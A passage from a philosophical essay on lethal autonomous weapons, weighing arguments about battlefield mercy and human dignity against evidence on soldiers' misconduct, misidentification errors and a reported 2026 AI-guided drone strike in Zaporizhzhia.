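Zając makes an exception for wars like the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides. Many of its soldiers were conscripts who faced heavy punishment for refusing to fight, and sparing each other could grow into an unspoken local truce that saved lives in both trenches.

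Zając's opponents mostly agree that nobody has a right to mercy. Renic calls it beyond duty for that reason, and Leveringhaus accepts that combatants have no claim against being killed. The disagreement is therefore about what mercy puts at risk, and machines change that. A soldier who spares an enemy risks his comrades' lives, but if that enemy will face only drones tomorrow, the risk is only to equipment. Zając himself expects that an army of robots could capture or disarm people far more often. His best argument against human mercy is therefore a reason to build restraint into machines, at least when there are no infantry or villagers nearby for the spared fighter to attack.

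Zając is most troubled by child soldiers and people forced to fight by threats to kill them and their families. He cites Paul Scharre's account of a small unit watching a village used by the Taliban when a child of about six came out to act as a spotter. Leaving the child alone meant failing the mission and risking an attack by a much larger force, but the soldiers never seriously considered shooting. A machine that treated anyone helping the enemy as a target might have fired. Zając would change the rules of engagement wherever such people are likely to appear, and he suggests that software could recognize many child soldiers by their height.

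He also predicts that armies would stop sending conscripts and children against machines because it would be futile, and compares this to the end of cavalry charges after the machine gun was invented. But generals in the First World War kept sending infantry, many of them conscripts, against machine guns for four years.

### Discretion that people abuse, or never had

The freedom that lets people be kind also lets them be cruel. Shany and Shereshevsky quote the legal scholar Heller (2023), who argues that anyone counting acts of compassion must also count the times when a soldier showed none and deliberately killed a civilian. Renic, who admires mercy, acknowledges that some soldiers enjoy killing and quotes one who found killing in a group exciting.

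Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending choice, not compassion. This doesn't help much, because a soldier who murders a prisoner has also made a choice. A better reply is that the law lets soldiers spare a lawful target but doesn't let them kill a protected person. An army could keep the freedom to spare and restrict the abuse by requiring a human to approve each attack and letting the weapon hold fire. Lussu could then let the officer finish his cigarette, but an angry gunner couldn't make the weapon fire on a marked hospital. This works only for abuses that the software can recognize, and only if the human sees enough of the target to feel anything about him.

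Heller goes further and concludes that humans are the problem, not the solution, when it comes to obeying the law of war. Schwarz and Renic object that he is comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines, when the systems militaries actually build put speed and volume first. This dispute about evidence doesn't show whether the freedom to spare has value of its own.

Another objection is that modern weapons have already removed most opportunities for mercy. Cantrell (2019), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a cruise missile can't be recalled after launch. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO pilots over Kosovo, who released their bombs from 15,000 feet without seeing the people below. Heller's example is reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy might be hiding without knowing who, if anyone, is there.

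Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires at a hillside still understands what it means to kill someone, and can take responsibility for it. That is true, but the soldier's understanding doesn't give anyone on the hillside a chance of mercy. Leveringhaus replies more directly that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no further human decision once it is on its way. He also accepts that if distance makes it nearly impossible to revise a decision to kill, many familiar weapons are more troubling than people assume.

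So how much mercy would be lost depends on what the machine replaces. An artillery crew shelling the trench from ten miles away would not have seen Lussu's officer light his cigarette. A drone with a camera might see it, and its makers could program it to hold fire. But the officer is worse off if the drone replaces Lussu, who chose not to shoot him.

New weapons can also end a custom of mercy without anyone deciding to abolish it. According to Cantrell, navies used to rescue as many enemy sailors as possible after a battle. As submarine warfare spread, crews abandoned the practice because surfacing to pick up survivors was too dangerous.

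### Whether a machine's restraint could be mercy

Engineers could make a weapon hold back in several ways, though it isn't obvious that any of them is mercy. The crudest is a lottery that gives each lawful target a 5% chance of being spared. Over 1,000 targets, it would spare about 50 people, as many as the soldiers did in the invented example, so it would restore the whole gap between actual harm and the ceiling.

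A lucky driver keeps his life, which is presumably what he wants most, but nothing about him affected the decision. The weapon was just as likely to spare a crew about to fire rockets at a town, which Renic would consider unjust. A second drone might also arrive and draw its own number. The driver's chance of surviving both is only one in 400, so the drones would need to share a record of whom they had spared.

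The lottery is a problem for the argument from choice. Shany and Shereshevsky value an open future, and they accept that even a soldier's whim keeps it open. A random number does too, and the driver can hope for a lucky draw about as reasonably as for a softhearted sniper. Anyone who thinks hoping for a lucky draw is worthless should conclude that what matters is a person making the decision, not unpredictability.

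A rule that spared anyone who posed no present threat would treat the driver better. He would live because he was asleep, which is at least a fact about him. The bather, Orwell's runner and probably Lussu's officer would live too. If the army announced the rule, enemy soldiers would also gain some safety they could rely on. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, is a precedent: it forbade troops to fire on sentries and outposts except to drive them in. But a rule that soldiers can count on is closer to a right than to a kindness, and any mercy in it comes from the people who adopted it.

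An army that followed the rule everywhere would also have to stop attacking headquarters, supply lines and resting troops. A general planning tomorrow's offensive poses no present threat, and neither does a driver delivering shells to the front. A narrower rule would limit the army much less. The drone could destroy the truck but first give the driver time to get away, as the helicopter pilots did for the tank crews.

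A system that weighed reasons could distinguish the driver from the general. It might consider what each man would do if he lived, whether he had any choice about fighting, and who would bear the risk of sparing him. If it spared the driver, he would get a decision based on his own case, and perhaps an explanation that made sense to him.

Whether he had received mercy depends on what else mercy requires. Zając thinks a machine counts, for practical purposes, as pursuing a worthy goal if its behavior is indistinguishable from doing so. Leveringhaus thinks such machines don't relate to people the way people relate to each other. Lussu did reason about whether to shoot the Austrian, but he started reasoning because he wanted a cigarette too. Renic adds that merciful soldiers often know that killing at that moment would destroy something in themselves. As far as anyone knows, killing does nothing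 like that to a drone.

The driver's comrades might care about this even if he doesn't. If the system kills the man in the next truck, that man's family could fairly ask why it judged his life less worth sparing, which they would have no reason to ask if a lottery had decided. Commanders would also find the system harder to predict than one that followed either of the simpler rules. If it had the full choice, it would weigh reasons to kill people as well as reasons to spare them.

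## Whether being killed by a machine violates dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject the full choice even if it saved lives. They think a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs that person however accurate it is, and they usually call the wrong a violation of human dignity. Philosophers call objections of this kind deontological, which means that they limit what people may do even to bring about the best result. (Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that dignity needs an open future is a separate one.)

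Several arguments go by this name, and they have different premises. Trying each of them on the same four cases helps to tell them apart:

- An artillery crew fires a shell at a map square where it expects to find enemy soldiers.
- A soldier lays a landmine, and an enemy soldier steps on it a week later.
- A sniper shoots an enemy soldier and feels nothing.
- A machine fights a battle and kills one civilian by mistake, where soldiers would have killed ten.

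Most people who accept war accept artillery and snipers. Landmines are more controversial, and most states have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A dignity argument against autonomous weapons could still be right if it also rules out these older ways of killing, but anyone who makes it has to object to them too.

### The victim as data

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that letting a machine determine whether to use force against someone may amount to treating that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". Heller quotes him at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. In his view, whoever decides to kill a person must at least recognize the target as a person. Software only compares measurements, such as heat and shape, with a pattern. Even when it correctly identifies an enemy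 soldier, nothing in the process has recognized a human being. Heyns wanted a human to make a new decision each time.

He also complained, in a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote in *Crimes of Dispassion*, that someone attacked by a machine can't appeal to the enemy's humanity, even in vain. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a related point about law. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, quotes him describing due process as a right to question the rules, and whether they fit the circumstances, before someone capable of understanding the answer. That is a good reason to keep software from sentencing people, but it applies poorly to a battlefield, where soldiers don't get a hearing before the enemy shoots them.

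Artillery is a serious problem for this argument. Gunners know nothing about the people they are about to kill except a grid reference, whereas a drone's classifier at least checks whether someone looks like a soldier. Heller adds bombers at 25,000 feet and "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked unidentified men because their behavior fitted a pattern. A landmine detects nothing about its victim except weight on a pressure plate.

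A defender could answer that the gunners know there may be people in the map square and decide to kill them. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon knows that too. The answer also changes the argument, which now depends on whether a person made the decision rather than on how much data went into it.

The sniper doesn't raise this problem, since he sees a man who could in principle plead with him. It isn't clear how much a futile plea matters, though. Heller quotes MacIntosh's suggestion that a human killer might make death worse, because the victim also knows the killer could take pity on him but won't.

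Many of the ten civilians would probably die from stray bullets or collapsing walls, without anyone having considered them as individuals. If dignity depends on that recognition, they wouldn't get it either, and nine of the ten would have survived if the machine had been used.

Other writers base the argument on what victims feel. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that the threat of drones causes more psychological harm than the threat of soldiers. Heller replies that this shows a fear of machines, not of autonomous ones in particular. Someone about to die from a missile usually can't tell whether a person or a program fired it.

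### Killing with nobody attending to the victim

Sparrow bases his argument on the killer's relationship to the victim. He takes this idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at him as a subject and express an attitude to him. On this account, a soldier who checks whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon does the checking, Sparrow writes, "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target lives.

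Sparrow then raises a strong objection to his own argument. The weapon may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. She doesn't know who they are, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates doesn't know either, and when a mine is laid, its victim hasn't yet been determined. If respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible here, and Sparrow accepts that some of the autonomous weapons then in early development probably did only transmit their users' intentions. But he adds that the more a weapon's advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out the officer's decisions.

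Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what people think. If most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, then for now it is. (How much public reactions should count is a separate dispute.) This lets Sparrow object to the autonomous weapon without objecting to the shell. But the wrong could disappear if people got used to the weapons, and he concedes that this makes the case against them weaker than critics might like.

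Skerker and colleagues think he misreads Nagel. On their reading, an attack respects a man if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and not for his ethnicity or location. This reverses some of the verdicts, because a machine's attack is respectful if it targets only soldiers, while shelling everyone in a map square may not be. The numb sniper satisfies Nagel's principle on either reading, because the principle concerns whom the attack is aimed at and why, and doesn't require any particular emotion.

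Purves and Jenkins argued that a machine that killed fewer civilians would satisfy Nagel's principle better than soldiers do. Sparrow answered that they considered only the people the machine spares and overlooked the people it targets.

### Killing without reasons

A sniper who feels nothing can still have a reason to shoot, for example that the man in his sights is about to attack his unit. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think a machine can't have such a reason. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they hold that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do. Acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. In just war thinking, the premise that soldiers should kill only for the right reasons goes back to Augustine.

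The shell passes this test because the gunners have reasons. The landmine also passes, because the soldier who laid it had reasons and the mine doesn't choose whom to kill. But a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would choose, so it would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't. Purves and his co-authors accept this odd result, but add that the more discriminating mine could still be better overall because it would spare civilians.

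Skerker and colleagues, including Purves and Jenkins, point out another weakness. A machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones, so it will never kill out of hatred. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives should welcome the machines.

### What combatants owe one another

Skerker and colleagues begin their own argument by asking why soldiers may kill each other. They think that by enlisting, a soldier in effect gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who give up the same right in return. This allows both sides to do their jobs without wronging each other. But he gives up this right only to beings that can have duties. Such beings must understand that moral rules differ from the rules of a game, and grasp what a life is worth. People learn this from having projects of their own and knowing that they will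 die.

A machine can't do that, they argue, so no soldier has given it permission to kill him. An officer can't transfer her permission to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers isn't allowed to pass them to another firm. So on this view, everyone a machine targets is an illegitimate target, even a soldier the officer could rightly have shot herself.

The killer must have the capacity to understand the killing but doesn't have to use it. The numb sniper meets this requirement if he can grasp what he is doing, even if years of war have dulled him. So does an officer on a submarine who launches a missile at people he will never see. An army of trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths would not meet it.

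Skerker and colleagues' argument doesn't count killing by landmine as a violation of dignity, because they concede that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a person kills. This is a large concession, since today's autonomous weapons work by rules and classification and so presumably don't violate dignity either. The argument is about future machines that follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do but still aren't moral agents. Strangely, this implies that if engineers improve a drone's software a little every year, at some point the officer who launches it stops killing people herself and starts outsourcing the killing, and only then does she wrong her victims. Skerker and colleagues don't say where that point is, and it is hard to see why the victims should object to better software.

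They also leave conscripts out of the argument, so it may not cover the driver of the truck. They offer it mainly to explain why many people find killing by machine grotesque. It could do that even if its account of soldiers' rights were false. To show that the aversion is justified, they would have to defend that account, which many philosophers of war reject.

### Killing as a system

Renic and Schwarz examine whole practices of killing instead of single attacks. In the Second Boer War, Herbert Kitchener's army hunted guerrillas in organized drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes could be taken for an enemy. These systems put people into broad categories and turned killing them into a routine task. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but deny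 that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

They accept that this problem is older than the machines but think the machines make it worse. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, they expect operators to defer to the software's authority, focus on procedure and stop seeing the targets as people. The operators also lose their own moral agency.

On this view, firing one shell at a map square is no great concern, but firing a thousand to meet a quota would be. An emotionally numb sniper may just be a troubled man, but an army that selected its snipers for numbness would be killing in the way Renic and Schwarz fear. Their argument also applies to people who rapidly approve a computer's list of targets, even though a human nominally makes each decision.

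They would probably question the case of the ten civilians because, if systematic killing weakens restraint, a machine that makes fewer mistakes in each battle might come with more battles or longer target lists. Evidence could refute that prediction, but not their further claim that people "deserve to remain free of predation from systems" unable to weigh their moral worth. That claim is close to Heyns's argument, though, and would also apply to landmines, which can't weigh anyone's moral worth either.

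### Whether the critics idealize humans

Heller thinks these objections compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and feels the gravity of each killing. Real soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive, and one drone pilot whom Heller quotes compared remote combat to a video game. If killing is ethical only when the killer feels its gravity, a lot of human killing is unethical. Some critics say the killer must also risk his own life, which would make most modern warfare unethical.

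Heller also says the critics treat machines too much like people. In his view, an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that humans gave it. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine could recognize Soviet submarines by sound and fire a torpedo at them. Hardly anyone objected that these weapons violated the crews' dignity.

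Schwarz and Renic reply that the critics' argument doesn't depend on soldiers behaving well, because even a cruel or careless soldier can understand what it means to kill someone and a machine can't. They also deny that critics believe machines make decisions as humans do. In their account, the critics object that the machine takes over a role that used to involve human judgment, and that writing rules in advance is not the same as deciding in the moment. Schwarz and Renic think Heller makes the opposite mistake of treating humans too much like machines, because he lists soldiers' biases and asks how well training can remove them.

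This is a good answer to the charge of idealizing humans. Schwarz and Renic's reply about the torpedo is weaker. They say it isn't comparable, because weapons that use AI to identify targets will choose from a much broader range and with more autonomy. That is a difference of degree, and it is a reason to object to broad orders more than to machines. A drone sent against one model of truck is closer to the torpedo than to a system that searches for people who seem threatening.

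But Heller's comparisons prove less than he thinks. If an autonomous weapon is like a landmine, consistency requires treating them the same way, which could mean rejecting both. Sparrow says the comparison might make people more uncomfortable with the weapons they already have.

### When dignity favors the machine

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, grants for the sake of argument that killing by machine expresses contempt. He imagines a university that has to clear disease-carrying vermin out of a derelict building. Few people would mind if the university sent a robot, which may be why sending a robot to kill humans seems to treat them as vermin.

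Kahn argues that dignity can sometimes require using an autonomous weapon, because attacking civilians also violates dignity by ignoring their choice not to fight. Suppose an officer in a just war needs to capture a position, and the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians on the way. If a machine could reliably tell civilians from fighters, Kahn thinks the officer may use it, and must use it if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities against a large group of civilians. He thinks this duty holds even if better soldiers are available, as long as the machine is more reliable than they are.

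Kahn reaches this conclusion by ranking violations of dignity. He counts torture, rape and slavery as violations of "basic" dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct his own life, and he puts failing to protect civilians as well as possible in the same group. He considers contempt for enemy fighters a lesser violation, so protecting civilians takes priority over avoiding it.

Kahn admits to asserting this ranking "rather dogmatically". Taken literally, it would justify treating any number of fighters like vermin to save one civilian. His example also gives the officer a machine that didn't exist when Kahn wrote. In 2022 he thought there were few if any situations in which an autonomous weapon would consistently distinguish civilians from fighters better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

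### A weapon that can only hold fire

These arguments give little reason to object to a drone that can only break off attacks, as long as every abort ends the attack. The software treats the driver as data when it checks for raised hands, but so does a hospital scanner, and neither wrongs him. A human decided to attack, and the software's ability to abort doesn't reduce whatever attention that person gave to the target. Nobody needs the right reasons, or anyone's permission, to refrain from killing. In Skerker and colleagues' terms, sparing the driver violates none of his rights, whether or not he has given up his right not to be attacked.

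Renic and Schwarz's worry does apply, because operators who rely on the block may stop looking at the target.

Even when a machine can choose between killing and sparing people, the dignity objection applies only to the killing. A machine that spares a sleeping driver hasn't violated his dignity, though it may have violated the next driver's if it kills him.

### A bar or a weight

Some critics think dignity rules out letting machines kill people under any circumstances. Heller quotes Amoroso and his co-authors, who hold that no improvement in the technology could override this objection. He also quotes Robin Geiss, who suggests that a human decision to kill may get its moral substance partly from its irrationality. If they are right, a force that must fight the battle in the last test case has to send soldiers instead of autonomous weapons, even though nine more civilians will die.

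Heller gives up too soon in saying that this can't be rebutted since people either accept the premises or they don't. We can fairly ask an absolutist why the bar rules out the drone but not the shell. The absolutist can also answer the case of the nine civilians better than Heller allows, by saying that the force could call off the attack. The bar leads to the loss of nine lives only if the battle has to happen, so Kahn's case, in which there is an atrocity to prevent, is a harder test.

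The civilians would presumably choose the machine if they could decide. Sparrow thinks such a choice hardly justifies using it, because people who must choose between danger from robots and danger from frightened soldiers are choosing under coercion. He is right that their choice wouldn't justify the attack. But if the attack will happen either way, it seems odd to protect dignity by ignoring what the people at risk want.

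Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat their objection as a weight. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" it. Someone then has to say how heavy the weight is. Count a civilian's death as 1, and let *d* be the extra wrong when a machine, instead of a person, kills someone. Suppose that 100 enemy soldiers also die in the test case, whoever fights the battle. Leaving out their deaths, which are the same either way, sending soldiers costs 10 and sending the machine costs 1 + 101*d*. The machine is better only if

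*d* < 9/101,

or about 0.09. Almost all of the dignity cost comes from the enemy soldiers, so if 1,000 of them died, *d* would have to be below about 0.009.

This assumes that the wrong adds up person by person, which fits Heyns better than Renic and Schwarz, who object to the practice as a whole. It also assumes that the people the machine replaces would have respected their targets. Someone who thinks that a shell reduces its victims to data just as much should count *d* on both sides when a machine replaces artillery, so that *d* roughly cancels out. A weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles violates no one's dignity.

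If dignity can be weighed against other considerations, the casualty figures matter again. With 100 enemy soldiers and *d* at 0.05, a machine that kills four civilians is worth using where human soldiers would have killed ten, but one that kills five is not.

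## Whether machines would spare more people than soldiers do

If saving lives can outweigh an affront to dignity, researchers need to find out whether machines would save any. A good test would compare soldiers acting alone, machines acting alone, and people supervising machines. It would put all three in the same situations and count how often each attacked a protected person and how often each let a lawful target go. The existing evidence comes from surveys, accident reviews, wreckage and laboratory games, and researchers gathered most of it for other purposes.

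### What soldiers report about themselves

Arkin's case that robots could behave better than soldiers drew on a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. An Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and a smaller group of Marines, and for the first time asked about ethics. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 37% of the soldiers had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily, and 6% had needlessly hit or kicked someone. Only 36% said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44% for injuring or killing an innocent one. In 2007, another 2,195 soldiers gave almost the same answers.

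The military journalist Sara Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A tenth of the troops surveyed admitted to hitting or kicking non-combatants, stealing from them, or needlessly damaging property. Some troops were clearly acting on their anger, although the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that angry troops were not doing so.

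The survey didn't measure how often soldiers shot a civilian by mistake, or how often they held fire when they could have killed. Whether a soldier swears at a farmer doesn't show whether he would shoot him, because a rude soldier may still be careful and a kind one can mistake a sickle for a rifle. The closest questions were about the rules of engagement. Some 11% of soldiers said members of their unit modified the rules to accomplish a mission, and 6% said members of their unit ignored them, though several soldiers may have been describing the same incident. This is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the ideal, but it can't show that a machine would do better.

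Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In late 2007, a US division in Iraq began training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* with their troops. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered a survey before the training with 421 who answered it about three months after the training. The share who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

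The study had no untrained comparison group, so part of the change may have had other causes. Soldiers may also be more willing to give the right answer when their leaders have just told them what it is. Still, if an hour or so of discussion can produce even half that change, a fair test would compare machines with well-trained soldiers, not those who filled in the 2006 survey.

Arkin expected machines to have an advantage because they don't feel fear or anger. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems in 2006 were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted it once they took account of how much combat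 a soldier had seen. That helps Arkin's case a little, because long exposure to combat wouldn't lead a drone to take revenge for a friend's death.

### Mistaken identity

Soldiers also kill people they would have wanted to spare. Larry Lewis found in a 2018 report for CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Troops mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them, often because they thought those people were about to attack.

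In 2011, an outpost in Kunar province had come under attack every day for a week when its soldiers saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. One seemed to have a slung weapon. They were girls cutting grass with metal sickles, and the soldiers took them for men because they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack on the girls killed one and wounded four.

In Uruzgan in 2010, the crew of a remotely piloted drone watched a convoy for about three and a half hours and described it to American troops nearby as a threat. Image analysts had told the crew that there were children in the vehicles, but the troops never heard about them. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The helicopter pilots stopped only when they saw people running away in brightly colored clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. They chose to preserve life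 in the middle of an attack, though too late for many of the victims. Brightly colored clothing isn't on Scholz and Galliott's list of protected things, and a programmer might never have thought of it.

Soldiers also attack their own side, even though markings should make that mistake easier to avoid. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered if it was the panel that identifies friendly vehicles. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were near. They decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. A simple program that broke off whenever it detected an orange panel might have done better, because nothing the controller said could have overridden the detection.

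Several sources of information can also be wrong at the same time. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

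Ramos concludes that humans must keep the decision in close ground combat, because software calculates probabilities but doesn't judge. His own story is awkward evidence for this, since human judgment failed in it. He accepts that software might have helped by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But his inputs all agreed, so a machine with only those inputs might have fired too.

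None of this gives an error rate. "About half" is a share of the casualties, not of the attacks. Suppose 100 attacks hit civilians whom soldiers took for fighters. That would be 20% of attacks if the soldiers had made 500 in all, but only 0.2% if they had made 50,000. Researchers would also need to count the times soldiers had a civilian in their sights and correctly held fire, but these are rarely reported.

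The American-led force in Afghanistan reduced its errors after General McChrystal took command in 2009. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less, and spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. Lewis thinks this worked largely because it left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the mission or to the force's own safety, which counts against critics' complaint that McChrystal's rules went too far toward sparing civilians. The results also suggest that an army can spare more people without handing the decision to a machine.

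### Whether most soldiers hold their fire

If soldiers often avoid shooting at the enemy, replacing them with machines could cause many more deaths even if the machines made fewer mistakes. The best-known evidence is S.L.A. Marshall's claim that no more than 15 to 20% of American infantrymen (he also gave the figure as 25%) fired their weapons in battle in the Second World War. Marshall, a journalist who worked as an Army historian, attributed this to an inner resistance to killing. If he was right, about four in five riflemen were in effect sparing the enemy, and no engineer has proposed a drone that would hold its fire that often.

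The number is probably worthless, though. In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) concludes that it was "probably a guess". He interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to several of his group interviews with soldiers in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered that Marshall asked open-ended questions and took a few cryptic notes, and that who had fired came up only incidentally. A captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe during the Second World War couldn't recall him ever asking about it.

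*S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) argues that Marshall's ratio would prove little even if it were accurate. His interviews covered one battle per company, so he couldn't know whether the same men failed to fire each time. Those who didn't fire may have been frightened, seen no target, or been under orders to hold fire until the enemy was close. Canadian officers in the same war mostly complained that their men fired too much. British and Canadian teams studied how more than 100 rifle companies used their weapons in 1944 and 1945, and they don't appear to have found widespread non-firing either.

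Engen accepts that informal truces happened, and memoirs like Lussu's show that some men held back on purpose. But no one has a reliable figure for how often soldiers spare a lawful target. The earlier example's figure of 50 fighters spared out of 1,000 was invented, and the real number could be five or 200.

### What autonomous weapons have done

In the best-documented recent case, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. It was heading for a gas station but crashed into a wall, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in the wreckage. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that it held unencrypted object-recognition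 software, so the investigators could read the code. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented.

In the newsletter article *The AI drone that killed on its own*, peace campaigner Staples (2026) adds that the software's makers had trained it to find propane tanks and that the wreck had no antenna.

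The deaths, the computer and the software are well documented. Ukrainian investigators inferred from this wreck and several others that the software chose the final target, and these accounts all rely on the same newspaper report. A missing antenna would be good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but it wouldn't show what the program had selected. In Staples' account, people sent the drone to a gas station and left it to find the tanks, although the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) could suggest that it roamed the city for victims.

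Even if the investigators are right, the case provides little evidence about how well software can tell civilians from soldiers. The drone missed and hit a wall, so its software apparently didn't misidentify the three people. Hitting the gas station's tanks might have been worse. A gas station is normally a civilian object, and if this one was, the people who chose it as a target were at fault, and better recognition software would only have helped them hit it.

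It is also a single crash. Outsiders don't know how many of these drones Russia has launched or how many found their targets. If one turned back because a person was in the way, it probably left no wreckage. The public record will therefore tend to include the cases where a machine failed to spare people and omit those where it succeeded.

Claims from other wars are weaker. In 2021, UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that these drones could attack without a data link. The report did not make clear whether any of the drones had selected a target by itself or killed anyone.

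Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned vehicles since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops gave themselves up to a US Navy drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns. Near Bakhmut in 2023, a Russian soldier signaled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its crew dropped him a note telling him to follow it. In both cases, people watching through the drone's camera decided to accept the surrender. These cases show that a drone can help someone surrender with no troops beside it, but not whether software would make the same decision.

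### Reliability depends on the place

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) responds to critics who argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. He argues that the law mainly regulates how people use weapons, so reliability depends on the context. His example is anti-tank weapons that recognize their targets by sound or ground vibration and may mistake construction or farm machinery for a tank. That is a reason for caution near a building site, but not for banning the weapons from a battlefield where there are only tanks.

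Suppose a weapon attacks everything it classifies as a tank, and it recognizes 95% of tanks but mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks.

| | Desert | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 100 | 10 |
| Tractors present | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tanks attacked, on average | 95 | 9.5 |
| Tractors attacked, on average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of attacks that hit a tank | 99.9% | 49% |

The software does not change from place to place, but in farmland most of its victims are farmers. A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what else is in the area.

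Wood reasons similarly about people who are out of the fight. The law protects a soldier who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, so Wood thinks a machine needs to recognize accepted signals but not read minds. He cites claims that South Korean sentry guns can already demand a surrender and recognize several signs of one, though these are claims about a product, not battlefield results.

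The law judges whether attackers should have recognized that someone was wounded by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who is badly hurt, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't, and the law doesn't expect him to. Wood thinks the legal standard for an autonomous weapon similarly depends on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. He denies that this excuses a poor weapon, because a weapon's limits also restrict where a commander may use it.

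The critics' best answer, which Wood reports, is that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully. Wood's own argument depends on the commander knowing what the weapon will encounter. But tractors move, and refugees may walk into an area that was empty at launch, so the longer a drone searches, the less reliable the commander's knowledge becomes. The Zaporizhzhia drone adds to the doubt, because its users apparently sent an experimental system into a city.

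One could also object that Wood's standard lets an army lower its own obligations. If the army replaces infantry, who can see that a man is wounded, with drones that can't, more wounded men may die without anyone breaking the rule that protects them. The duty to take precautions limits this, but only where a less harmful weapon is feasible.

Ramos and CNA partly agree. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. CNA recommends trying them first in easier settings, such as underwater or in air defense, and moving to harder ones after learning from experience. But a weapon that shoots at missiles has few chances to spare anybody. A drone hunting trucks on a public road would encounter drivers, medics and families, and success against missiles wouldn't show how the drone would treat them.

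### When the machine disagrees with its supervisor

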